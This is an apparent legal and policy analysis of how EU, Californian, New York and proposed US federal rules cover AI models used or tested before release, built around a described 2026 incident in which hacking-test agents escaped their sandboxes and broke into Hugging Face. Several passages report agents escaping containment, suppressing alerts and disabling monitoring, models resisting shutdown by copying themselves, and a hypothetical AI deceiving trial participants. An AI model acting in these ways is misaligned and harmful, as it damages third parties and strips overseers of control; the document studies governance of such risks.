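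Counting only the runs in which an agent could reach the internet would ignore the benefit of keeping agents isolated. Suppose two developers each do a million cybersecurity runs. The first lets 10,000 runs reach the internet and causes ten break-ins. The second lets only 100 reach it and causes one. The first developer's rate would be one break-in per 1,000 runs with internet access and the second's would be one per 100, so the second would look ten times worse even though it caused a tenth as many break-ins.

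Dividing by all the cybersecurity runs gives the second developer proper credit for its sandboxes. Dividing by the hours that agents spend on such work would be better still, because runs vary a lot in length and the agents behind the Hugging Face attack worked on their tasks for unusually long. Each incident should also have a grade for severity. These changes wouldn't remove every difference between developers, but the resulting rate would be much harder to manipulate than one based on all transcripts.

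These rates are useful for comparing how carefully developers test. A low rate shouldn't reduce what a developer owes, since Hugging Face's loss is the same even if OpenAI ran millions of other tests safely.

Calculating an incident rate also requires a reasonably complete list of incidents. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator comparing developers would therefore need to know how thoroughly each had searched its records and whether its agents could have interfered with those records.

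## The EU AI Act and the line between development and release

The AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, can demand AI developers' records, inspect their offices and fine them. But its power over a test like OpenAI's depends on the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that mostly applies once a company has released an AI system or started using it.

### What the Act counts as release

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU. "Placing on the market" means much the same as it does in product liability. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use or starts using it itself in the EU.

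The rule for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, is narrower because only placing one on the market counts. A model is the trained software at the core of a system. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, it becomes a system once the developer adds other components, such as a user interface.

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before release. Pre-training a model or testing it in a sealed simulation is therefore mostly outside the Act, although other EU laws still apply. Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research, and this exclusion can last for a system's whole life. The Act grew out of EU product-safety law, and starting regulation at release suits goods that can't hurt anyone before they leave the factory.

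### Tests on the public

The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. Suppose a company wants to try out a recruitment tool on real job applicants. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, along with credit scoring, policing and several others. Article 60 lets the company run the test before release, but it first has to send a plan to the national authority. According to the European Commission, the authority has 30 days to respond, and the plan is approved if it doesn't. The test can last six months and can be extended by up to six more, and inspectors can visit unannounced.

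Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires the applicants' informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and they can ask the company to reverse or ignore the tool's decisions. That protects a rejected applicant fairly well, but it can't undo a physical injury. Developers of police tools can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test has no negative effect on the people involved.

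If the test causes a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, the company has to tell the authority within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. It also has to fix the problem immediately or stop the test. The authority can also suspend the test.

The company is liable for any damage under ordinary EU and national law. The Act gives victims no new legal claim, so they would usually have to prove negligence. Unlike EU law on drug trials, the Act doesn't require insurance.

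A company can get closer supervision, and some protection from fines, by joining a regulatory sandbox. This is a legal arrangement, unlike the sandboxes that OpenAI's agents escaped from, which were isolated computers. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system, and the authority gives guidance throughout. If the company can't reduce a significant risk, the authority can suspend the test or remove the company from the sandbox.

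The authority can't fine a company for breaching the Act if the company followed the plan and the guidance in good faith, but the company still has to pay for damage to third parties. It can also ask for a report on its work in the sandbox and use it to show that the finished system complies with the Act.

The rules on real-world testing probably wouldn't have covered the break-ins of 2026. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include testing a model's hacking ability. The Act also defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay isolated. A company may therefore need approval to try a recruitment tool on 50 volunteers, but not to run hundreds of hacking agents with their safety filters off.

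### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world tests outside a sandbox | High-risk uses such as recruitment | Also products such as toys and medical devices and, if a country allows it, cars and aircraft |
| Deadline for national sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2027 |
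| EU-wide sandbox for companies | None | The AI Office may set one up for systems built on a developer's own general-purpose model |
| Serious incidents with most high-risk systems of that kind | Report to a national authority | Report to the AI Office |
| Main duties for high-risk systems | From August 2026 or August 2027 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The EU-wide sandbox would suit the largest AI developers, which build their products on their own models, but smaller companies get priority.

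Countries that allow tests of cars and aircraft under the new Article 60a of the EU AI Act must keep Article 60's main safeguards, including consent, incident reports and liability for damage. But a pedestrian crossing in front of a test car probably doesn't count as a participant in the test, so the consent rule wouldn't have protected someone in Elaine Herzberg's position.

The new testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main duties for selling a recruitment tool won't apply until December 2027, so for now the Act seems to regulate the tool's tests more strictly than its sale. A developer could object that no system counts as high-risk yet, because the Omnibus also postponed the classification rules.

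The Omnibus didn't change the exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), or the duties for general-purpose models in Article 55.

### Duties that start when training starts

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can have duties under the Act long before release. The Act classifies these models as having systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

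Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The assessment must cover risks from developing the model as well as from releasing and using it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with the main pre-training run, and the developer has to assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. Before that run, the developer should also estimate how much computing power the model will need. If it expects to cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

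In the Commission's view, a developer that starts pre-training a model in January and plans to release it in October should assess the model's risks throughout the nine months before release. But under Recital 97, the duties for models apply once the model is on the market. The two positions are consistent if the early duties depend on the later release. A developer that abandons the model in September would then probably never have owed them.

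| Duty | When the work has to start | If the developer never markets the model |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of expecting to cross the threshold | Unclear |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Start of the main pre-training run | Probably no duty |
| Protect the model from theft | Start of the main pre-training run | Probably no duty |
| Write technical documentation | In time for release | No duty |
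| Publish a summary of the training data | In time for release | No duty |

However, one sentence in Recital 97 provides that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. A court might rely on it to apply those obligations to an unreleased model, although the word "relevant" leaves room for argument.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the line between development and release matters. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, so if the model is on the EU market, OpenAI has to assess the risks of testing it. OpenAI probably had no such duty for the research model, which it never meant to release. Arba Kokalari's view that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules is hard to accept for such a model.

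### The Code of Practice

Developers can show they are meeting their Article 55 duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. The Code's list of systemic risks includes cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the events of July 2026 involved both.

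Developers that sign the Code promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and a full assessment before release. Under Measure 4.2, they continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge these risks acceptable.

This works like a stopping rule, except that the developer sets the limit and decides whether the model has crossed it. The Code wouldn't have required OpenAI to ask anybody before restarting its cybersecurity tests in July.

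Developers also have to send the AI Office a report on each model. It covers how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to develop it further over the next six months. The AI Office can therefore learn about some internal use, at least for models that developers release.

### Does internal use count as release?

A company can finish testing a model and use it internally without ever selling it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use in the EU but accepts that the question is open.

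Take an American company whose engineers use an agent, built on the company's own model, to help develop its next model. The company will never release the agent. Pistillo finds four ways in which Article 2 might apply:

- **Putting into service.** This includes a company's own use of a system in the EU, so it would cover the agent if engineers in a Dublin office used it.
- **Placing on the market.** This requires supply for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. An EU law on deforestation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of placing on the market and leaves little difference between that and putting into service.
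- **Using a system in the EU.** The Act also applies to deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems, if they are in the EU. The Dublin office would qualify, but most of the duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, so this would add little.
- **Using a system's output in the EU.** The company might run the agent only in California but send its research results to Dublin. The Act covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

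| Argument | No link to the EU | Dublin staff receive the results | Dublin staff use the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting into service | No | No | Probably yes |
| Placing on the market | No | Probably no | Doubtful |
| Using a system in the EU | No | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Using its output in the EU | No | Probably yes | Probably yes |

Pistillo then considers three objections. First, the Act covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, so a company could argue that putting one into service internally doesn't count. Pistillo replies that an agent is a system, not just a model. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Otherwise, the Act would cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models and leave out those built on the most powerful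 ones.

A company might also rely on the exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6), but only if the agent served no other purpose. The Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which counts work as scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, training a model with a hidden goal to see whether auditors can find the goal would be scientific, but helping to build the company's next product would not. Pistillo concedes that the line is blurry, because some scientific projects are as big as the Large Hadron Collider, and a purely scientific discovery can end up in a commercial model.

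The last objection is that Article 2(8) excludes development before release. Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends when staff start using the agent for real work, because the company has then put it into service. This reading fits the wording, but a company could call its early internal use a test. OpenAI's limited internal use of its model for long-running tasks could plausibly count as a test or as putting the model into service.

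Pistillo gives too little weight to another part of Recital 97, mentioning it only in a footnote. That part exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission guidelines similarly treat internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for a product or service, or affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo quotes the guidelines on internal processes but leaves out these conditions.

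The Act could still apply to the American company under these conditions. If the agent does much of the work on a model that the company later sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that using the agent was essential, even if no one in Europe used it. The company could reply that its engineers would have finished the same model without the agent, only more slowly.

If the company has no staff or customers in the EU, the Act would be very hard to apply, even if the agent attacked a European company's servers during a test, because the victim of an attack doesn't use the agent's output in any ordinary sense. The attack might affect Europeans' rights by exposing their data, but the company would argue that it was only testing the agent, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act.

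### Risk that grows from one model to the next

Even if the Act covered every internal model, the Commission would still assess models one at a time. Suppose a developer's first model has a 0.10% chance of causing a disaster each year, and each later model is 5% riskier than the one before. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor will see the same small increase every time.

| Models released | Yearly risk from the newest model | Yearly risk from all of them together |
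|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 1.25% |
| 15 | 0.20% | 2.14% |

The last column assumes that all the models stay in use and that their risks are independent. The fifteenth model is about twice as risky as the first, but the combined risk of all fifteen is 21 times as high as the first model's. Most of that growth comes from the number of models, since fifteen models with a risk of 0.10% each would have a combined risk of about 1.5%. If each model replaced the previous one, the total risk would only double.

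The Code of Practice allows a comparison of this kind. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a safe reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would increase the risk. The new model can't score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, though the developer can disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk.

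This makes sense for a minor update, because repeating every test would cost a lot and reveal little. But a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model assessed under the Code can become a reference for later ones, and the Code doesn't seem to require developers to keep using the same reference. Small differences could therefore build up over several releases, as in the middle column of the table.

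The Code limits this by requiring developers to define levels of risk in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and to decide which are acceptable. A model that reaches an unacceptable level should fail even if it is barely riskier than the previous model. This works only if the tests can detect small changes and the developer doesn't loosen its limits as its models improve.

Comparing every new model with the same early reference would also prevent the gradual drift. It wouldn't prevent the growth in the last column, because fifteen models that are each as safe as the first could still be much more dangerous together. London and Kimmelman's objection to reviewing drug trials one at a time applies here.

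The AI Office could start adding up a developer's risks from the reports it receives on each model. But if the Act doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company, the developer may not have to report on it, and the total would leave out models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

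## California, New York and federal bills on models used inside the company

California and New York have AI laws that apply to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, and they cover models that the developer uses only internally. But most of the duties concern possible catastrophes, and neither law makes a developer pay for the harm it causes.

### What California requires before release

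California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It is narrower than a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee called the law's approach "very light-touch". The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

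The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also explain how the company reviews these risks before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so the company chooses its own limits.

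Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't see these summaries. The company must also publish a report on each new model it deploys, but a model counts as deployed only if it is made available to outsiders for something other than development or evaluation. OpenAI would not have had to publish such a report on the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

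SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. An engineer who notices a problem but whose job doesn't cover these risks has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

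Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, such as a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the developer's own framework.

### What counts as an incident in California

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

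- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or changes to them or theft of them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

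A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

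OpenAI probably didn't have to report the July 2026 break-in under this law. The company lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

The definition of deception comes closest. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was supposed to measure hacking, not whether agents would undermine OpenAI's own controls. But escaping through a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive, and the state would also have to show an increased risk of catastrophe. In October, OpenAI reported that its internal agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That ability fits the definition better.

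SB 53's other duties did apply, assuming OpenAI's models exceed the computing threshold. OpenAI had to have a framework that dealt with internal use, and had to follow it. If OpenAI promised monitoring in the framework but wasn't running it on these tests, it could owe up to $1 million. It could owe the same for a misleading statement about how it managed catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. California's lawsuit instead alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, which have no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

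### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

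The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including its four kinds of incident. The main differences are as follows.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Quarterly, or a schedule the regulator accepts |
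| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement before developing or running a frontier model in the state |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The shorter deadline won't help with a break-in like July's, because New York's definition of an incident would exclude it too. The Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so a research model that stays on a developer's Californian servers might fall outside it. The Act also doesn't let victims sue.

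### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the government evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. Regulators could demand a developer's code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper point out that the bill allows enforcement only when a company releases a system externally. A developer could therefore avoid penalties for a dangerous model by keeping it in house.

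Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies would have to be able to shut down their most expensive AI systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Covered incidents include:

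- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which has no minimum level of harm

However, the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left that environment by the time they attacked Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym qualifies. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so its drafters couldn't have had OpenAI's disclosure in mind when they wrote the exclusion.

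The bill is also limited to companies that offer their technology to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, but the bill might not cover a research model that it never offered to anyone. In any case, a shutdown order would have come too late in July, because OpenAI connected its agents to the attack about a week after it ended. Such an order may also be hard to carry out, since Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to resist being switched off, including by copying themselves and disabling the switch.

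The FRONTIER Act, another bill from July, is much better suited to an accident of this kind. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Trahan said the attack on Hugging Face could be the first of several escalating accidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's list of incidents but drops the condition that somebody is hurt, so a developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if it injured nobody.

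By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if this counts, OpenAI's report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Somebody outside OpenAI would then have known about the problem, although a report alone wouldn't have stopped the tests.

The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess them, including their internal use of models, at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Harm the developer had already caused would matter only as evidence of future risk.

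None of these bills was close to passing in the autumn. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported plans for a Senate bill but no timetable for a vote. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the House version as in committee. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

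Like the AI LEAD Act, these bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes President Trump as opposed to regulation. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) notes that Trump promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, although AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree.

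### Harms below the thresholds

The state laws count harm one incident at a time. Suppose 1,000 agents escape from separate tests and each causes $5 million in damage without hurting anyone. The total is $5 billion, but no single incident comes near the $1 billion threshold, so the developer may not have to report any of them. A regulator might treat them as one incident if they had a common cause, such as Anthropic's misconfigured tests, but the laws don't provide for combining unrelated incidents.

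| Event | Reportable under SB 53 and the RAISE Act? | Under the AI Kill Switch Act? | Under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test and causes $5 million in damage | No | Unclear, because of the testing exclusion | Yes |
| 1,000 agents do the same in unrelated incidents | No | Unclear | Yes, each time |
| An agent escapes a test and injures one person | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
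| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in separate conversations | No | Possibly | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |

The suicides fall outside most of these rules because the developer hasn't lost control of the chatbot and no single incident kills more than 50 people. The AI Kill Switch Act might cover them because it doesn't explicitly require the 10 deaths to come from one incident.

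The same thresholds limit what developers have to assess in advance. A company that expected 100 break-ins a year at $5 million each, or $500 million in total, could leave this damage out of its summaries to California. It would have to include a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 billion disaster if the risk was foreseeable and material, although the expected damage is only $2 million. Lawmakers have good reason to worry about disasters that no company could pay for, but a regulator who sees only those risks can't estimate a developer's cumulative harm.

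### Assessing a risk and answering for harm

Most of these rules require developers to study or report a risk, rather than to pay when it leads to harm.

| Rule | What it counts | Grounds for a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| State safety frameworks and internal-use summaries | Catastrophic risk, as the developer assesses it | Missing documents, misleading statements or breaking the company's own framework |
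| State incident reports | Mainly injury or catastrophic harm | Failing to report |
| New York's registration rule | Paperwork | Failing to file or pay fees |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Risk, as the government evaluates it | Breaches involving released systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious harm and loss of control | Lacking a way to shut a system down, failing to report or ignoring an order |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, with outside assessment, and loss of control | Breaking the rules on safety documents and reports |

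Suppose a developer's internal model causes $2 billion in damage, but the developer followed its framework and reported the incident on time. It would owe no penalty under SB 53, while a developer that had never harmed anyone could owe up to $1 million for omitting a required summary. The first developer's victims would have to sue under another law, which California and New York both still allow.

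The paperwork could help victims win a negligence case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that following common practice isn't always enough to avoid liability. In a 1932 case, operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care even though few tugs carried one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. A company's published framework could show what precautions it thought necessary, and a risk assessment could show that it had foreseen the danger. But the victim would still have to prove that the company's carelessness caused the damage.

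### Three gaps in the rules

Even as a way of informing regulators, these laws have weaknesses. Kwon and Casper identify three.

The California and New York laws both refer to models used "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A developer could give a powerful model to 50 researchers and decide that this wasn't extensive enough to need a review. The federal Risk Evaluation Act leaves internal systems out of its enforcement.

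California and New York ask for quarterly summaries and yearly framework reviews, but don't define which changes to an internal system require an earlier update. If a developer files a summary on 1 April and gives its agents access to the open internet on 2 April, the regulator might not learn of the change until July.

The states receive summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and they can't check the summaries independently. New York's register will list the companies that build frontier models, but not the models they use internally. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, regulators could demand much more information, but they would first have to know which company to ask. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in.

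California's whistleblower rules reduce this last problem a little, because an employee can tell the state about something the company left out. The FRONTIER Act's audits would do more, because auditors could examine records and systems directly.

### What developers could disclose

Neither state law specifies what a summary of internal risk should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest questions in four categories.

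| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and programming, and how internal models differ from public ones |
| Usage | What the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to training systems a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Which monitors are running, and whether the company has tested if a model can fool them |
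| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

They suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, which would partly solve the problem of fixed checkpoints. The question about monitors might have been the most useful one before July, because an honest answer would have shown that OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on its riskiest tests.

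Letting outsiders check a company's answers can also make the company safer. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't know about, so a written summary from the company couldn't have included them.

### The case against wider duties

For now, cost is a fairly weak objection to disclosure. Charnock and colleagues accept that the tests they recommend are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, but the biggest developers already run many of them before a release, and SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties.

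Too many reports could be a bigger problem. California says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The FRONTIER Act might require a separate report on each of these within 72 hours. Regulators could then struggle to pick out the serious ones, as they did when self-driving car companies had to report trivial bumps. Regulators could instead ask for full reports on serious incidents and a regular count of minor ones, along with the number of test runs. The count would also show harm that adds up from many small incidents.

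Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Disclosing how much of its computing power a company uses for internal work could reveal its research strategy, and news of a big increase might push competitors to speed up. Details of safeguards could also help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. This is reasonable, but a company like Hugging Face would then have to trust the regulator to act on what it learned.

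Defining internal use may be the hardest problem. Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues think this leaves out too much, because a developer may also write training data or maintain its own infrastructure with a model it sells. They define internal models by the sensitive work the models do, whether or not the public can also use them.

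Neither definition clearly covers the tests that led to the July break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't available only inside the company, because OpenAI was selling it. It was also being tested, and Charnock and colleagues' list of sensitive work covers only models that help to carry out tests. The research model was internal, but Kwon and Casper distinguish a system in use from one still in development, and OpenAI could say that it was only testing the model. SB 53 doesn't define internal use, so OpenAI could make the same argument about its quarterly summaries. Legislators could avoid the dispute by naming testing in the duty to assess internal risks.

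## Proposals to charge developers for risks taken during development

Requiring developers to assess the risks of their tests wouldn't make them pay when a test goes wrong. Several legal scholars have proposed charging developers for the harm or danger they create, or supervising them more closely beforehand. Four of these proposals could apply to models that developers never release.

| Proposal | What the developer pays for | Does somebody have to be hurt first? |
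|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Harm from the dangerous part of its work, however careful it was | Yes |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Harm, plus the larger disaster it risked | Yes, but the injury can be small |
| Negligence | Harm caused by carelessness | Yes |
| Entity-based regulation | The cost of supervision, and fines for breaking the rules | No |

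### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, that stay dangerous even when people are careful. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for identifying them. The table applies these factors to tests of hacking ability run with the safety filters off.

| Factor | Hacking tests without safety filters |
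|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Low for each run, at about one break-in per 47,000 in Anthropic's first search, but developers do many runs |
| Harm likely to be great | Possibly, since an agent could release a worm or damage important systems |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Disputed |
| Activity is uncommon | Yes, few companies do it |
| Unsuitable place | Hard to apply, though testing with a route to the internet is a little like blasting in a city |
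| Danger outweighs value to the community | Doubtful, because the results help developers choose safeguards |

Pre-training a model that only predicts text would not meet most of these criteria, so strict liability would cover only part of development. Even for hacking tests, it is unclear how much danger would remain if developers were careful. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert about the break-in at Hugging Face in time. If that is right, the break-in is good evidence of negligence but weak evidence that hacking tests are dangerous even when run carefully.

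The newer Restatement (Third) requires only that an activity be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Physical harm includes property damage, but a break-in that only exposes data might not qualify.

Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits AI because even its creators admit they don't know what it can do. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. Strict liability is supposed to make companies use what they know about preventing harm. If they don't know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises them.

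A penalty can still make a company do less of something dangerous, which is Shavell's main argument for strict liability. A negligence rule controls how carefully people do something but usually not how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a driver who takes a much longer route to the shops because it is prettier. The longer trip puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call it negligent.

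The same could happen with tests. Suppose a developer runs hacking tests in batches. Like the careful test described earlier, each batch costs the developer 2 units and causes 3 units of expected harm to outsiders. The first batch is worth 9 units to the developer, the second 8, the third 7 and so on. Under negligence, the developer runs eight batches, because the eighth still covers its cost of 2. Under strict liability, each batch costs the developer 5 units, so it runs only five, which is the right number if nobody else benefits from the tests.

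Ramakrishnan objects that other people often do benefit from AI development. If each batch also gives the public 2 units of benefit by making later products safer, the best number of batches is seven. A developer would then run two too few under strict liability and one too many under negligence. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how much the public gains from a test, which is hard to measure.

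Shavell and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would keep strict liability and subsidise the public benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could do this well for a model with thousands of uses. A developer with a general subsidy would still have a reason to make its model refuse useful questions, such as what dose of a medicine is safe, if it had to pay whenever somebody misused the answer. This objection is weaker for testing, because a government could pay for the tests whose results it wants.

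Judges might not impose strict liability on AI developers without new legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually don't apply strict liability to makers of dangerous things once they have sold them. The second limit wouldn't protect a developer whose own test went wrong. But Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread to many more companies, and under the newer Restatement an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous.

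### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability has little effect on the risk of disasters that would cost more than a company owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for such a risk when a smaller, related accident reaches court.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The jury would compensate them for their injuries, then add punitive damages for the much greater harm that a system willing to deceive people might have done.

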